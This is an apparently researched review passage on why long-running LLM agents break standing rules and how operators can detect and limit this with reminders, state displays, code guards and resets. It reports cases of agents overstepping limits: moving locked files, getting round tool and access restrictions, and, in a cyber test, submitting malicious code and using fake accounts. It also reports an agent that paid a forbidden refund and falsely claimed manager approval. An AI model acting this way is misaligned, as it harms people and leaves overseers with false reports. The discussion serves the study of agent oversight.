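McMillan's comment rule required the agent to add something. The lock rule in the archive forbids something, as do many of the rules operators care about most, such as a ban on sending customer data outside the company. An agent can meet a requirement with one visible act, but it has to follow a prohibition every time it has a chance to break it.

### Prohibitions and requirements over 25 turns

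*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports that models follow prohibitions less often as a conversation gets longer, but keep following requirements. The study ran 4,416 trials with twelve models in March and April. Each model investigated a fault in a web application, using simulated tools that returned scripted results. At turn 2, it read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three rules required every reply to start with the word STATUS, contain an incident number and end with a fixed tag. The other five banned bullet points, code blocks, headings, the first person and the word "however". At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked the summary against all eight rules.

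These are the shares of summaries by Mistral Large 3 that followed each rule:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% | 53% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 93% | 77% | 53% |
| No headings | 100% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| No "however" | 100% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| STATUS at the start | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
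| Incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tag at the end | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure, a fall in compliance from 73% to 33% by turn 16, is for the ban on bullet points alone. Average compliance across the five prohibitions fell from 95% at turn 5 to 80% at turn 16 and 71% at turn 25. Falling compliance with the ban on code blocks accounts for most of the rest of the decline.

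Gamage recorded results for individual rules in only three other models. Qwen 3.5 followed the bullet-point ban in 60% of summaries at turn 5 and 10% at turn 25, but it left out the required tag in more than half of its summaries at every depth. Nemotron 120B was erratic on both kinds of rule. Gemma 4 31B broke no rule in 178 trials under the same conditions. For the remaining eight models, we know only the share of summaries that broke at least one rule. Between turns 5 and 25, this share rose from 3% to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 16% to 27% for Claude Sonnet 4, and fell from 10% to 3% for GPT-4.1. The changes for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 could be due to chance. None of the twelve models is close to today's frontier.

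The 30 trials in each cell of the table also provide less evidence than 30 different conversations would. Gamage ran each model at temperature zero, where it picks its most likely next word, and used one script with the same tool results, so the trials are close to 30 repetitions of a single conversation. They reliably show what Mistral does in that conversation, but another script might give a different curve.

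### What made the prohibitions fail

Gamage argues that as the conversation adds text to the context, the policy file gets less of the model's attention, until it no longer outweighs the model's tendency to use bullet points. In a regression on 4,004 trials, the number of tokens in the context predicted broken rules (p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁸), but the turn number did not significantly improve the prediction (p = 0.78).

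In some trials, Gamage added descriptions of 20 extra cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total, to vary the length independently of the turn. At turn 5, the extra text lowered Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point ban from 73% to 50%. At turns 10, 13 and 25, compliance was the same with and without it, and at turns 16 and 20 it was slightly higher with it. If length were the main reason Mistral broke the rule, the extra text should have lowered compliance at those later turns too, since even the longest trials reached only about 35,000 tokens.

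In another control, Gamage replaced the cloud tools with slightly longer descriptions of monitoring tools for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The replacement reproduced 38% of the harm in Gemini and none of it in Llama. The content of the tool descriptions evidently mattered more than their length, so, again, the length effect found in the regression may have been an effect of content.

Models may also have copied their own earlier replies, a form of the self-conditioning described earlier. If a model breaks a rule by using a bullet point at turn 8, that reply stays in its context as a bad example, while a reply that includes a required incident number stays as a good one. Gamage acknowledges the problem but argues that copying can't fully explain why requirements survived, because compliance with them would then have been high from the start. But Nemotron included the incident number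 in only 37% of summaries at turn 5 and in 100% at turn 25, which is what we would expect if correct examples accumulated. Replacing the earlier replies with correct ones, as Sinha and colleagues did with running totals, would show whether copying explains the pattern.

The scoring also favours requirements over bans in long replies, because one bullet point anywhere breaks the ban, while one incident number anywhere meets the requirement. If a model avoids bullet points in 97% of the places where it could use one, a summary with 10 such places will have no bullet points 74% of the time, and a summary with 36 will have none only 33% of the time, although the violation rate per place is the same. Later summaries had more of the investigation to cover and may have been longer, and Gamage notes that the analysis doesn't adjust for reply length.

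The paper proposes a "Safe Turn Depth", the turn at which compliance drops below 50%. It reports 10.6 turns for Mistral, with an interval from 5.0 to 16.7, and 7.1 for Qwen. The name is misleading, because an agent that breaks a rule in nearly half its replies isn't safe. The measure can also miss a model that fails from the start. With the extra tools, Nemotron followed the bullet-point ban in less than half of its summaries at every depth, yet its Safe Turn Depth is listed as more than 25.

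### From bullet points to security rules

Gamage describes the formatting rules as "structurally identical" to security rules such as a ban on revealing passwords. Both kinds appear in the context and forbid something, and in Gamage's view the model's training reinforces neither. Gamage acknowledges that nobody has tested whether compliance with security rules decays at the same rate.

The experiment gives a reason for doubt, because results differed so much across the five prohibitions. Many models use bullet points and code blocks by default in technical summaries, so the bans on them work against a strong habit at every list or command. Models have no comparable habit of printing passwords when they summarise a fault. Training probably also supports many security rules. In the compaction tests in *Governance Decay*, losing a rule did far less harm when models tended to follow it anyway.

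Some security rules do resemble the bullet-point ban. For example, an operator might forbid the agent to name internal servers, but a summary of a fault would naturally name the servers affected. Adding that rule to Gamage's script would directly test whether the agent follows it, because the agent already has to say which components the fault affected to answer the final request.

How the rules reached the model also matters. They arrived as the result of a tool call, when the user told the model to read the policy file and acknowledge it. Gamage calls them system-prompt instructions, but the system prompt only described the debugging job. Developers commonly train models to prioritize the system prompt over text from tools, so the same rules might have lasted longer in the system prompt. Gemma's success also can't be explained by its server reinserting the system prompt, one of Gamage's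 suggestions, because that would not have repeated the rules.

### Why a study of single replies found the reverse

A month earlier, *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) found that prohibitions were among the most robust rules, though it tested single replies rather than agents. Mittal took 90 prompts, each with a formatting rule that a program can check, and added unrelated work, such as trivia questions or arithmetic problems. The models were o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B.

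Compliance was 86% to 89% when the models received the prompts alone. Adding five arithmetic problems lowered it to between 67% and 72% and increased the average reply from 538 to 1,150 tokens. The losses varied by type of rule. With one added problem, compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and 17 for each of the other two models. Compliance with a ban on particular words did not fall for any model, and compliance with a ban on commas fell only for DeepSeek, by 11 points. Mittal ran only six prompts of each type, three times each, so a 50-point drop can come from three prompts.

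The two papers agree that a ban applies at every word, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. Mittal argues that models keep following a ban because each word gives them an occasion to apply it, whereas a required closing phrase comes due only after hundreds of words about something else. Gamage argues that models break a ban because they have to suppress a habit at every word. Neither paper measured what happens inside the models, so both explanations are guesses.

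The results conflict less than the conclusions, because the studies mostly tested different rules. Where the rules are similar, the results usually agree. Gamage's ban on "however" held in at least 90% of summaries for all four models, much like Mittal's bans on words. The requirement Qwen missed most was the tag at the end of the reply, which resembles Mittal's closing phrase. Mittal did not ban bullet points but did require an exact number of them, and DeepSeek's compliance with that rule fell by 44 points. Rules about list formatting therefore held poorly in both studies, whether they banned something or required it.

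Repetition may explain part of the remaining difference between Gamage's and Mittal's results. Gamage's models had to include the required items in every reply, so they could copy them from the previous one, whereas Mittal's models had to produce the closing phrase only once, with no earlier example. But having examples to copy isn't enough to keep an agent following a requirement, because McMillan's agent could see functions it had already commented correctly and still added the comment less often as it worked.

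The distinction between prohibitions and requirements also depends on wording. In Gamage's policy file, the rule behind the main result is "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points", which is both a requirement and a prohibition. An investigator could give one group of models only the first half and another group only the second. If both groups switch to bullet points equally fast, the models' habit of writing bullet points is a better explanation than the type of rule.

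### When a correct decision misleads the agent

An agent's history can also cause a violation even when every earlier decision was correct. Suppose the archive agent sees that beta.log was locked, learns that the lock has been lifted, and correctly moves the file. Four files later, it reaches gamma.log, which is still locked, and moves it too.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* with 13 open-weight models small enough to run on one graphics card. The agent worked through a queue of ten requests to delete files, approve refunds or remove software packages. The seventh item was always one it should have left alone, such as a file under a legal hold (an order to preserve evidence). In half of the episodes, the third item was ordinary. In the other half, it resembled the seventh, but an authority had lifted its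 restriction. For example, it might be a file whose hold the legal department had released. The two queues were otherwise identical, so the seventh decision came equally late in both and was equally hard apart from the precedent.

These are the shares of episodes in which some of the models acted on the forbidden item:

| Model | After an ordinary item | After a look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.5% | 52.9% |
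| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 25.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.0% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5% | 23.4% |
| granite-4.2-8B | 5.2% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 1.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0% | 0.3% |

The table shows each model at the sampling settings that produced the largest effect in the main tests, so it overstates the effect at typical settings. At the settings shared by all models, Qwen3.8-27B and Seed-OSS-36B had no violations in either half. The effect is large for the models at the top of the table, and it is well established because it reappeared with new items and in queues of 20 or 30.

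One look-alike precedent raised violations about as much as four did, and the rise persisted when eight items separated the look-alike from the forbidden item, so the effect did not behave like a gradual loss of the rule. How closely the precedent resembled the forbidden item mattered more. When the forbidden item was a $2,400 refund, Qwen3.5-4B never approved it without a precedent, but approved it in 13.5% of episodes after a properly authorised refund of $210 and in 56% after one of $2,150.

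Tian and colleagues then edited the histories to find out what the agents were relying on. When they changed the record to show the agent skipping the look-alike, the agent became more likely to skip the forbidden item too. The same edit to an ordinary item had about a fifth of the effect. Writing each item's current status next to it removed at least 87% of the precedent's effect in every model tested this way, and it worked better than restating the rule in the cases where they compared the two. The agents seem to have copied the earlier decision instead of checking whether it applied.

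In the main experiment, the agents had to infer from a file's label that they should not delete it, because the instructions did not state the restriction. Tian and colleagues also tested an explicit standing rule. They took the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a company policy, and added a rule against lifting a line's suspension after the contract had ended. Unlike in the main experiment, the models reasoned before acting. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning broke the rule in 18 of 384 episodes after an ordinary change to an account and in 237 of 384 after correctly lifting another suspension. Qwen3.5-9B broke it in 2 and 19 of 768 episodes, respectively. Reasoning had protected Qwen3 models from their own earlier mistakes in the running-total task, but it evidently doesn't always protect an agent from a misleading precedent. All the episodes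 involved the same 24 customers, so the result may not carry over to other cases.

This comparison covers two kinds of history and gives no violation rate by turn. Benchmarks in the τ-bench family mainly grade the conversation as a whole, so they don't show whether agents follow company policy less often late in a conversation. Researchers could test this by placing the same forbidden request at turns 5, 20 and 40 of a τ²-bench task, with only harmless requests before it. If the earlier requests weren't controlled, a higher violation rate at turn 40 might only mean that late turns are more likely to follow a request that resembles the forbidden one.

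Starting a new session doesn't remove the danger if the session contains the same look-alike precedent. Tian and colleagues sent Qwen3.5-4B the same forbidden request ten times, each time in a new session. The agent complied at least once for 45% of items with the precedent in the queue, compared with 7% without it. If requests were independent, a violation rate of 30% per request would imply 97% over ten requests. The measured figure is much lower because the risk differs between items, and repeating a request does no harm when the agent reliably protects the item.

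### Telling a forgotten rule from a disregarded one

A log of commands can show that an agent broke a rule, but seldom why. After each summary in Gamage's experiment, the models answered a question about the time between two logged events, but nobody asked them to state the formatting rules. Mistral may have forgotten the ban on bullet points, or it may have broken the ban while still able to recite it.

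To distinguish these cases, the investigator can return to the step just before the violation and make several copies of the run. In one copy, the agent lists the rules that apply to the job. The question shouldn't mention the rule at issue, because that would give the answer away. In another, the agent says whether the planned action is allowed and why. In further copies, the investigator restates the rule or supplies the current state, and then lets the agent continue. For the ban on moving locked files, the results might look like this:

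| When asked | What stops the violations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves out the rule | restating the rule | forgotten rule |
| The agent gives the rule but thinks the file is unlocked | supplying the lock's current value | wrong belief about the state |
| The agent gives the rule and the lock correctly | neither | disregarded rule |

A rule counts as "disregarded" here if the agent can state and apply it when asked but breaks it anyway, whether or not it does so deliberately. The small models described earlier, which moved files that an accurate table listed as locked, would fall into this group.

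The investigator also needs to replay the run unchanged. If an agent breaks the rule in 30% of runs from a given point, 70% of unchanged replays from that point will avoid the violation. Restating the rule would then seem to fix 70% of violations even if it had no effect. Several replays with a neutral message in place of the rule would give the right baseline and also show whether any interruption makes the agent more careful.

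A test of reminders should restate the rule and change nothing else. Mittal's reminders raised compliance to at least 90%, but the version with reminders also dropped the original writing task, and with one arithmetic problem the average reply shrank from 624 tokens to 317. Shorter replies may be easier to keep within the rules, so the higher compliance may not mean that the models had forgotten their instructions.

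As with questions about the state, a correct answer about a rule doesn't prove that the rule influenced the agent's command. Restating a rule can improve compliance by adding emphasis, even if the agent had never lost the rule. The result is more informative when restating fails, as it did for most of the agents in the study of open-source contribution rules.

The table suggests that the failures in the precedent study came from a wrong belief about the state. When Tian and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict before each command, most of the models they asked wrote "ALLOWED" in the episodes where the precedent misled them. Supplying the item's status removed most of the effect, which is further evidence that the models had the state wrong. There were exceptions. In one episode, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning judged a refund to be a violation, paid it anyway, and wrote in its closing summary that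 a manager had approved it, so an operator who read only the summary would have found nothing wrong.

### Evidence from two reports of October 2026

The same kind of replay gave a different result for a much stronger model. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%). This rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses for its general releases. Because it is a rate per run, it also can't show whether the risk grew as a run went on.

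*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that, in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a software maintainer and used fake accounts to press for its acceptance. UK AISI reran the situation as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often acted against people even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that this would harm real people. Simple forgetting is a poor explanation, because the model had the relevant knowledge available. Mythos 5 could often say what was wrong with its own action, whereas most of the models that Tian and colleagues asked said the forbidden action was allowed.

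The case isn't a clear example of a disregarded limit, though. While acting, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It may have sincerely believed this, or it may have been justifying something it was going to do anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Their finding also weakens any test that relies on the agent's own verdict, since a verdict of "ALLOWED" may be a justification rather than a belief.

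Sometimes an agent's false belief comes from its instructions. In September, Anthropic described four earlier incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected it to the internet. An agent in that position can break a limit while correctly remembering everything it was told, and an investigator who only restates the original instructions would repeat the false claim.

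Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two weeks before the reports on the UK incident, describes a wider set of cases. In some, Claude got around the limits of a tool or reached data behind an access restriction. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects outside the company. These cases don't look like forgetting, because an agent usually has to notice a limit to get around it. They also can't be used to calculate a violation rate, because they are examples without a count of how often Claude could have broken a rule.

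A limit built into a tool differs from a standing rule. An agent whose download tool rejects an address may take the rejection for a technical fault and look for another route, as a programmer would with a broken link. Replaying the case with an explicit ban on other routes would help show whether the agent misread the limit or disregarded it. If the agent then stops, it had probably taken the limit for a fault, and clearer instructions may be enough. If it can repeat the ban but still looks for another route, the operator needs a control that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

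## What keeps an agent on track

A wrong belief, a lost rule and a disregarded rule each need a different remedy. These failures can occur together over a long session. When they do, the operator may be better off starting a new session or using a model trained for long sessions.

### Supplying the true state

Reasoning at each step and numbered events help an agent work out the state for itself. Alternatively, the harness can supply the state. In the archive, it could read every file's lock after each step and show the agent the list.

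Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, measured what such help is worth. They built three games in which a program can compute the true state and a best move at every step:

- In ListWorld, the agent deletes items from a list, from left to right, until it matches a target. Each deletion changes the positions of the later items, and the agent can't undo a mistake.
- In TreeWorld, it opens the branches of a tree one at a time to find a particular value.
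- In GridWorld, it walks across a grid to a goal and tries to avoid holes.

An "oracle", a program that is always right, then took over one skill at a time. One oracle stated the current state. Another set a small subtask for the next step, so the agent didn't have to plan ahead. A third deleted the history and left only the current state. The rise in the success rate estimates how much the agent's weakness in that skill lowers its performance. If an agent wins 30% of games alone and 50% when it sees the true state, the estimated loss from imperfect tracking is 20 percentage points.

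The size of the gain also depends on the agent's other weaknesses. Suppose an agent wins only when it has both a correct state and a good plan, and it independently has a correct state in 60% of games and a good plan in 50%. It wins 30% of games. The state oracle raises this to 50%, a gain of 20 points. If the agent already has the planning oracle, the state oracle raises its success from 60% to 100%, a gain of 40 points. A small gain can also mean that the model did not use the information, as sometimes happened when Qwen3-8B was given the accurate table of locks.

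Rakhsha and colleagues mainly tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, with their reasoning mode switched off. Knowing the true state helped most in TreeWorld, where an agent at a dead end has to remember which branches it hasn't opened. It hardly helped in GridWorld, where the state is a single position that changes by one square per move. The models probably tracked that position well already.

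Larger models gained more from the state oracle than smaller ones. However, Rakhsha and colleagues gave the larger models longer games, so that all the models started from similar success rates. A longer game has more state to track, which may explain the difference. Game length doesn't as easily explain why deleting the history helped the two smaller models but hurt the two larger ones, since the larger models had longer histories to clear away. Adding the true state to the history therefore seems safer for stronger models than replacing the history with it.

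In many jobs, no program can compute the whole state. *DeReAct* (2026) describes a substitute, a short record that a model rewrites after every command. The record has separate fields for the task's requirements, the current state and unresolved problems, and the model is prompted not to remove the requirements before the task succeeds. The state field can still contain a mistake, which will carry over into later steps. The harness could protect the requirements better by copying them word for word instead of having a model rewrite them.

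### Restating the rule

A reminder puts a fresh copy of the rule near the end of the context. The tests in *Governance Decay* showed that this clearly helps when compaction has removed the original. The evidence that it helps is weaker when the original is still in the context.

Gamage found that compliance with some prohibitions declines over a conversation, and recommended restating them at least every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3. Gamage states in the abstract that such reminders restore compliance, but none of the experiment's three conditions included one. The intervals come from the Safe Turn Depth, at which compliance with the bullet-point ban has already fallen to 50%.

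In the existing trials, compliance at turn 5 was 73% for Mistral and 60% for Qwen. A reminder would bring compliance back to about that level if it worked as well as the first reading of the policy. When the context also contained 20 extra tool descriptions, Qwen followed the ban only 10% of the time at turn 5, so a reminder every seven turns would probably do little.

In the MetaAct study, Zhao and colleagues found that stating a rule in the prompt barely changed how often agents broke it. They also tested reminding the agent just as it proposed a forbidden action. The harness blocked the action, quoted the rule and allowed two more attempts. The agent then complied in 52 of 59 cases in WebShop (88%), but in only 60 of 171 in ScienceWorld (35%). Many of the ScienceWorld cases may come from a few stuck agents, because the harness there also blocked repeated actions that changed nothing.

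Training a model to restate its task doesn't guarantee that it will stay on track either. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on examples in which GPT-5.4 restated the task before each action. As training went on, the model became more likely to stick to the original task's action when the task changed.

Reminders also take up context. A 100-token rule adds 10,000 tokens over 1,000 steps if the harness repeats it every ten steps, and a 2,000-token policy adds 200,000. The harness can keep the context short by deleting the old copy each time, although the model still has to process the new one.

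Reminding an agent of a rule doesn't correct a wrong belief about the state. An agent that wrongly thinks gamma.log is unlocked can agree never to touch a locked file and then move gamma.log. An instruction to run "stat" before every move would help more, because the result gives the agent new information about the lock. Similarly, the precedent study by Tian and colleagues found that showing an item's status worked better than restating the rule.

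### Checking the action in code

The harness can also pass each proposed command through a small program, called a guard, that either lets the command run or blocks it and returns a reason. A guard works even when the agent is wrong about the state or ignores the rule.

In MetaAct, a model reads records of failed and successful runs, chooses from six types of rule and fills in the details. A fixed program turns the result into a guard that can block an agent's actions, then replays the recorded runs to find which actions the guard would have blocked. MetaAct accepts a guard only if it would have blocked actions in at least 30% of the failed runs while blocking few useful ones.

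The six types of guard cover a narrow range of mistakes. A guard can require one action before another, or stop the agent from repeating an action that changed nothing, redoing something already done, or returning to a place it has left. It can also replace a vague reference such as "the substance" with the item it refers to, or limit an action to objects relevant to the task.

Zhao and colleagues compared guards with the same rules written as text, using DeepSeek-V4-flash:

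| Measure | No added rule | Rule as text | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld episodes with a violation | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| ScienceWorld score out of 100 | 44.5 | 44.3 | 54.6 |
| WebShop episodes with a violation | 40% | 39% | 1% |

The guard raised the WebShop score by 8 points. Blocking bad actions therefore helped the agents do their tasks, at least where a bad action could end the episode or waste one of a limited number of steps.

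The gain in score is less certain than the fall in violations. MetaAct scored 62.1 on ScienceWorld in another comparison in the same paper, and averaged 50.8 over three repetitions. Those repetitions also had a violation rate of 16.7%, compared with 0% in the table. The table's figure covers only the rule about what to focus on first, and the higher figure may include other rules.

The explanation that comes with a block matters too. With GPT-4.1-mini, telling the agent which rule it had broken raised the ScienceWorld score by 5.7 points but left some violations. Also blocking the action eliminated those violations and raised the gain to 8.6 points.

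MetaAct produced an acceptable guard for only 10 of the 30 kinds of task in ScienceWorld. Adding a sixth rule type to the earlier five didn't increase coverage. Most of the rejected guards would have blocked nothing in the failed runs, so the main difficulty seems to be turning a description of a mistake into an exact test for it.

A guard can also block too much. An early guard for WebShop, built only from failed runs, wrongly blocked actions in 61% of successful runs. Agents using two older guard systems completed 34% and 30% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 80% for a simple agent without guards. Guards can also interfere with one another. When Zhao and colleagues combined many guards with overlapping rules, the share of blocked actions rose from 35% to 51%.

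Running a guard uses no model tokens, but when a guard blocks an agent, the agent uses more tokens to reason again. MetaAct used about 85,000 tokens per ScienceWorld episode, roughly twice as many as ReAct, a standard method that alternates reasoning and actions. In WebShop, MetaAct used fewer tokens than ReAct.

The archive's guard would be simple. It has to check whether the file is locked, refuse the move if it is, and prevent the background process from changing the lock between the check and the move. An agent with permission to unlock files can unlock gamma.log first and then pass the check, so the operator has to restrict the unlock command too. A ban on revealing confidential plans is much harder to enforce this way, because no short program can recognise every sentence that reveals one.

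### Starting a new session with a handover

Even capable agents do worse when a task is part of a larger project. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tested frontier models on 32 everyday projects that can take thousands of steps. The best model completed 38.5% of the subtasks, and none finished a whole project. The models did substantially better on a selection of subtasks when given each one separately and scored the same way. Some of this difference may come from earlier mistakes, because later subtasks build on earlier results. Resetting the context wouldn't remove those mistakes, because they would still be in the files.

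At a reset, the harness ends the session and starts another with a short handover. In *Mosaic* (2026), a system for search agents, the new session receives the user's original question and a summary that the model wrote at the end of the old session. Training rewards the final answer and shares the credit among all the sessions and summaries, so the model can learn to write summaries that help the next session find the answer. But this reward does little to train the model to preserve rules that don't affect the answer.

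Handovers can also pass on outdated facts. *Experience Rot* (2026) had agents do one or more tasks and then a final task of the same kind. When what they had learned was still valid, they succeeded 97% to 100% of the time. When it was out of date and the earlier tasks were still in the conversation, their success rate fell to 46% after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten.

Outdated experience did less harm when it was moved into notes for a new session. On final tasks that depended on the earlier task, it lowered success by 53 points when it stayed in the conversation and by 20 to 30 points when the agent had notes. The drop was smaller with notes even though 60% to 73% of the agents' memory files recorded the old field or value. Agents with notes searched the documentation in 24% to 34% of cases, compared with 2% for agents with the full conversation. This probably explains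 part of the improvement. A handover in the archive should therefore quote the standing rule in full, list the completed moves, and tell the new session to check each lock instead of giving its last known value.

Resets also discard useful experience from a long session. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) ran five agents on the same research tasks with and without experience carried over from earlier tasks. With that experience, each of the five found useful solutions sooner on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6's final results also improved substantially and nearly matched those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did best after resets. The benefit varied widely between agents and kinds of task.

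An agent can even lose its task. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, quotes an OpenAI report from October about an agent whose context was reset mid-task. The agent turned to an unrelated malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorized recipient to an outgoing email, but never ran them. Zava recommends that the harness reload the task and its permissions before the agent can use any tool again, and that operators force a reset in a test environment to see what the agent does next.

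### Training on sequences of tasks

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent starts each task from a clean state, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. The agent never has to work among files and mistakes it left behind in earlier tasks. If training instead runs through a sequence of tasks without resets, an action that makes a later task harder also lowers the agent's total reward.

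Romain Froger and colleagues tested this approach in a 2026 paper, *No Reset*. According to Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, they turned two benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into continuous sessions in which conversation, memory and files carry over. Agents that did well on separate tasks were noticeably less reliable in these sessions. Training on sequences of tasks made them more reliable, including on kinds of task not included in the training. Voss gives no figures for either effect.

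*CRONOS* (2026) trained models to control robot arms, either with regular scene resets or through longer stretches without them, then had the models perform four tasks in a row. Both kinds of training led to similar results on the first task. On the second, one model succeeded 40% of the time when trained without regular resets and 26% when trained with them. For another model, the rates were 33% and 18%. The gap was larger by the fourth task. A robot that leaves an object in an awkward place makes its next task harder, much as a coding agent does when it leaves behind a broken file. But these models don't have to follow standing rules or read a long conversation, so the result is only indirect evidence about language agents.

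Developers can also train agents to hand over information through notes or files. Yanxi Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model alternate between solving a task and updating its notes about the environment, and they train it on the whole sequence. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) includes a series of six shopping sessions. The environment clears the conversation after each session, so the agent can respect the customer's earlier requirements only if it has saved them in a file.

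### Comparing remedies fairly

To compare remedies, an investigator can save a set of histories just before a decision and continue each one under every condition. Suppose the archive agent is about to decide on a locked file in 100 histories and on an unlocked one in another 100. These are invented results:

| Remedy | Tried to move the locked file | Moved the locked file | Moved the unlocked file |
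|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 90 |
| Rule restated | 12 | 12 | 54 |
| True locks displayed | 5 | 5 | 92 |
| Guard | 20 | 0 | 90 |

The reminder cuts violations by 40%, but it also cuts correct moves by 40%, so the agent is less active but no better at telling the files apart. The list of locks corrects most of the wrong decisions. The guard prevents every violation but doesn't change the agent's decisions, which the investigator would see only by counting blocked attempts.

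For coding agents, *SWE-Residual* (2026) provides shared starting points of this kind, taken from 111 tasks that another agent left unfinished. In the larger group of tasks, the inherited code already passes 91.6% of the tests on average. An agent that did nothing would therefore score well on the share of tests passed, so the number of completed tasks is a better measure.

Tests on saved histories can miss some of a remedy's effects. A blocked agent may spend the rest of the job looking for another route, and a reminder may lose its effect after fifty repetitions. The histories may also contain earlier mistakes that the remedy would have prevented. The investigator also needs complete runs, from the same initial states and with the same step limit. The results should include the violation rate per opportunity, the share of jobs completed, and the tokens used.

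## What a violation rate says about leaving an agent unattended

An operator tested the archive agent in complete runs, where it had 300 opportunities to break the lock rule and never did. Tonight's job will contain about 1,000 opportunities, and nobody will be watching. The test doesn't show that the violation rate is zero, because an agent that breaks the rule once in a thousand opportunities would still get through 300 without a violation 74% of the time.

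### What a clean test establishes

If the agent breaks the rule with probability p at each opportunity, independently of the others, its chance of no violation in n opportunities is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If an agent commits no violations in 300 opportunities, the upper bound on its violation rate is about 1%. At that rate, a job with 1,000 opportunities could still produce about ten violations. The true rate may be far lower, but we can't assume so from this test. A single violation would have raised the bound to about 1.6%.

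Showing that a job is likely to finish without a single violation takes much more testing. To be 95% confident that tonight's job has at most a 5% chance of containing any violation, the operator has to show that the rate per opportunity is below about 0.005%. That takes some 58,000 opportunities without a violation, or about 59 full-length trial jobs.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. That is a large improvement, but GPT-6 Astra's true rate could still be above zero, and how far above depends on the number of cases. With 50 cases, it could be as high as 6%, and with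 1,000, as high as 0.3%.

The 3/n bound assumes that the opportunities are independent, which is rarely true within an episode. If the 300 opportunities came from 30 episodes of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each episode, they carry as much information as about 81 independent ones. The bound then rises to 3.7%, or 37 violations in tonight's job. If the agent either keeps the rule for a whole episode or ignores it throughout, the test has only 30 independent observations and the bound is about 10%. The operator can't tell which case applies from a test with no violations, because estimating the correlation requires some violations.

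Dependence also affects how violations are spread over jobs. A rate of 1% could mean ten violations in every job, or 1,000 violations in one job out of a hundred. In the second case, an operator could run dozens of jobs without seeing a problem.

### How much harm a violation does

Two of the violation rates in earlier sections are almost the same. Claude Code left a required comment out of 32% of the functions it wrote, and an email agent deleted messages without approval in 30% of sessions after compaction. A short script could add the missing comments, but the deleted messages might be impossible to recover.

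The operator can weigh frequency against harm by multiplying the expected number of violations by the cost of each. These figures for tonight's job are invented:

| Violation | Expected number | Cost of each | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves a locked file that someone can move back | 10 | $5 | $50 |
| Moves a locked file that another program needs overnight | 1 | $300 | $300 |
| Deletes the only copy of a file | 0.02 | $50,000 | $1,000 |

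The rarest violation accounts for most of the expected harm and is the hardest to rule out by testing. An expected 0.02 violations in 1,000 opportunities is a rate of 0.002%, and lowering the upper bound to that rate would take 150,000 opportunities without a violation. Removing the agent's permission to delete files is easier than running a test that large.

Some violations can be undone only for a while. If an agent wrongly moves a file out of a folder at 11 p.m., and a backup program deletes its copy of any missing file at midnight, the mistake is easier to repair before midnight than after. An operator who plans to undo mistakes in the morning has to know what else will act on the affected files overnight.

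### Beyond the tested length

Each test episode had ten opportunities for a violation. Tonight's job has 1,000 in one episode, so the last 990 come later in the episode than any that were tested. The 3/n bound applies to those 990 only if the risk of a violation doesn't change as the episode goes on.

This assumption failed badly in the compaction experiments in *Governance Decay*. With the full conversation in context, there were no violations in 189 episodes, which gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the violation rate if the episodes were independent. After one compaction, the measured rate was 30%. A test too short to trigger compaction therefore can't put a limit on the violation rate of a job that does trigger it.

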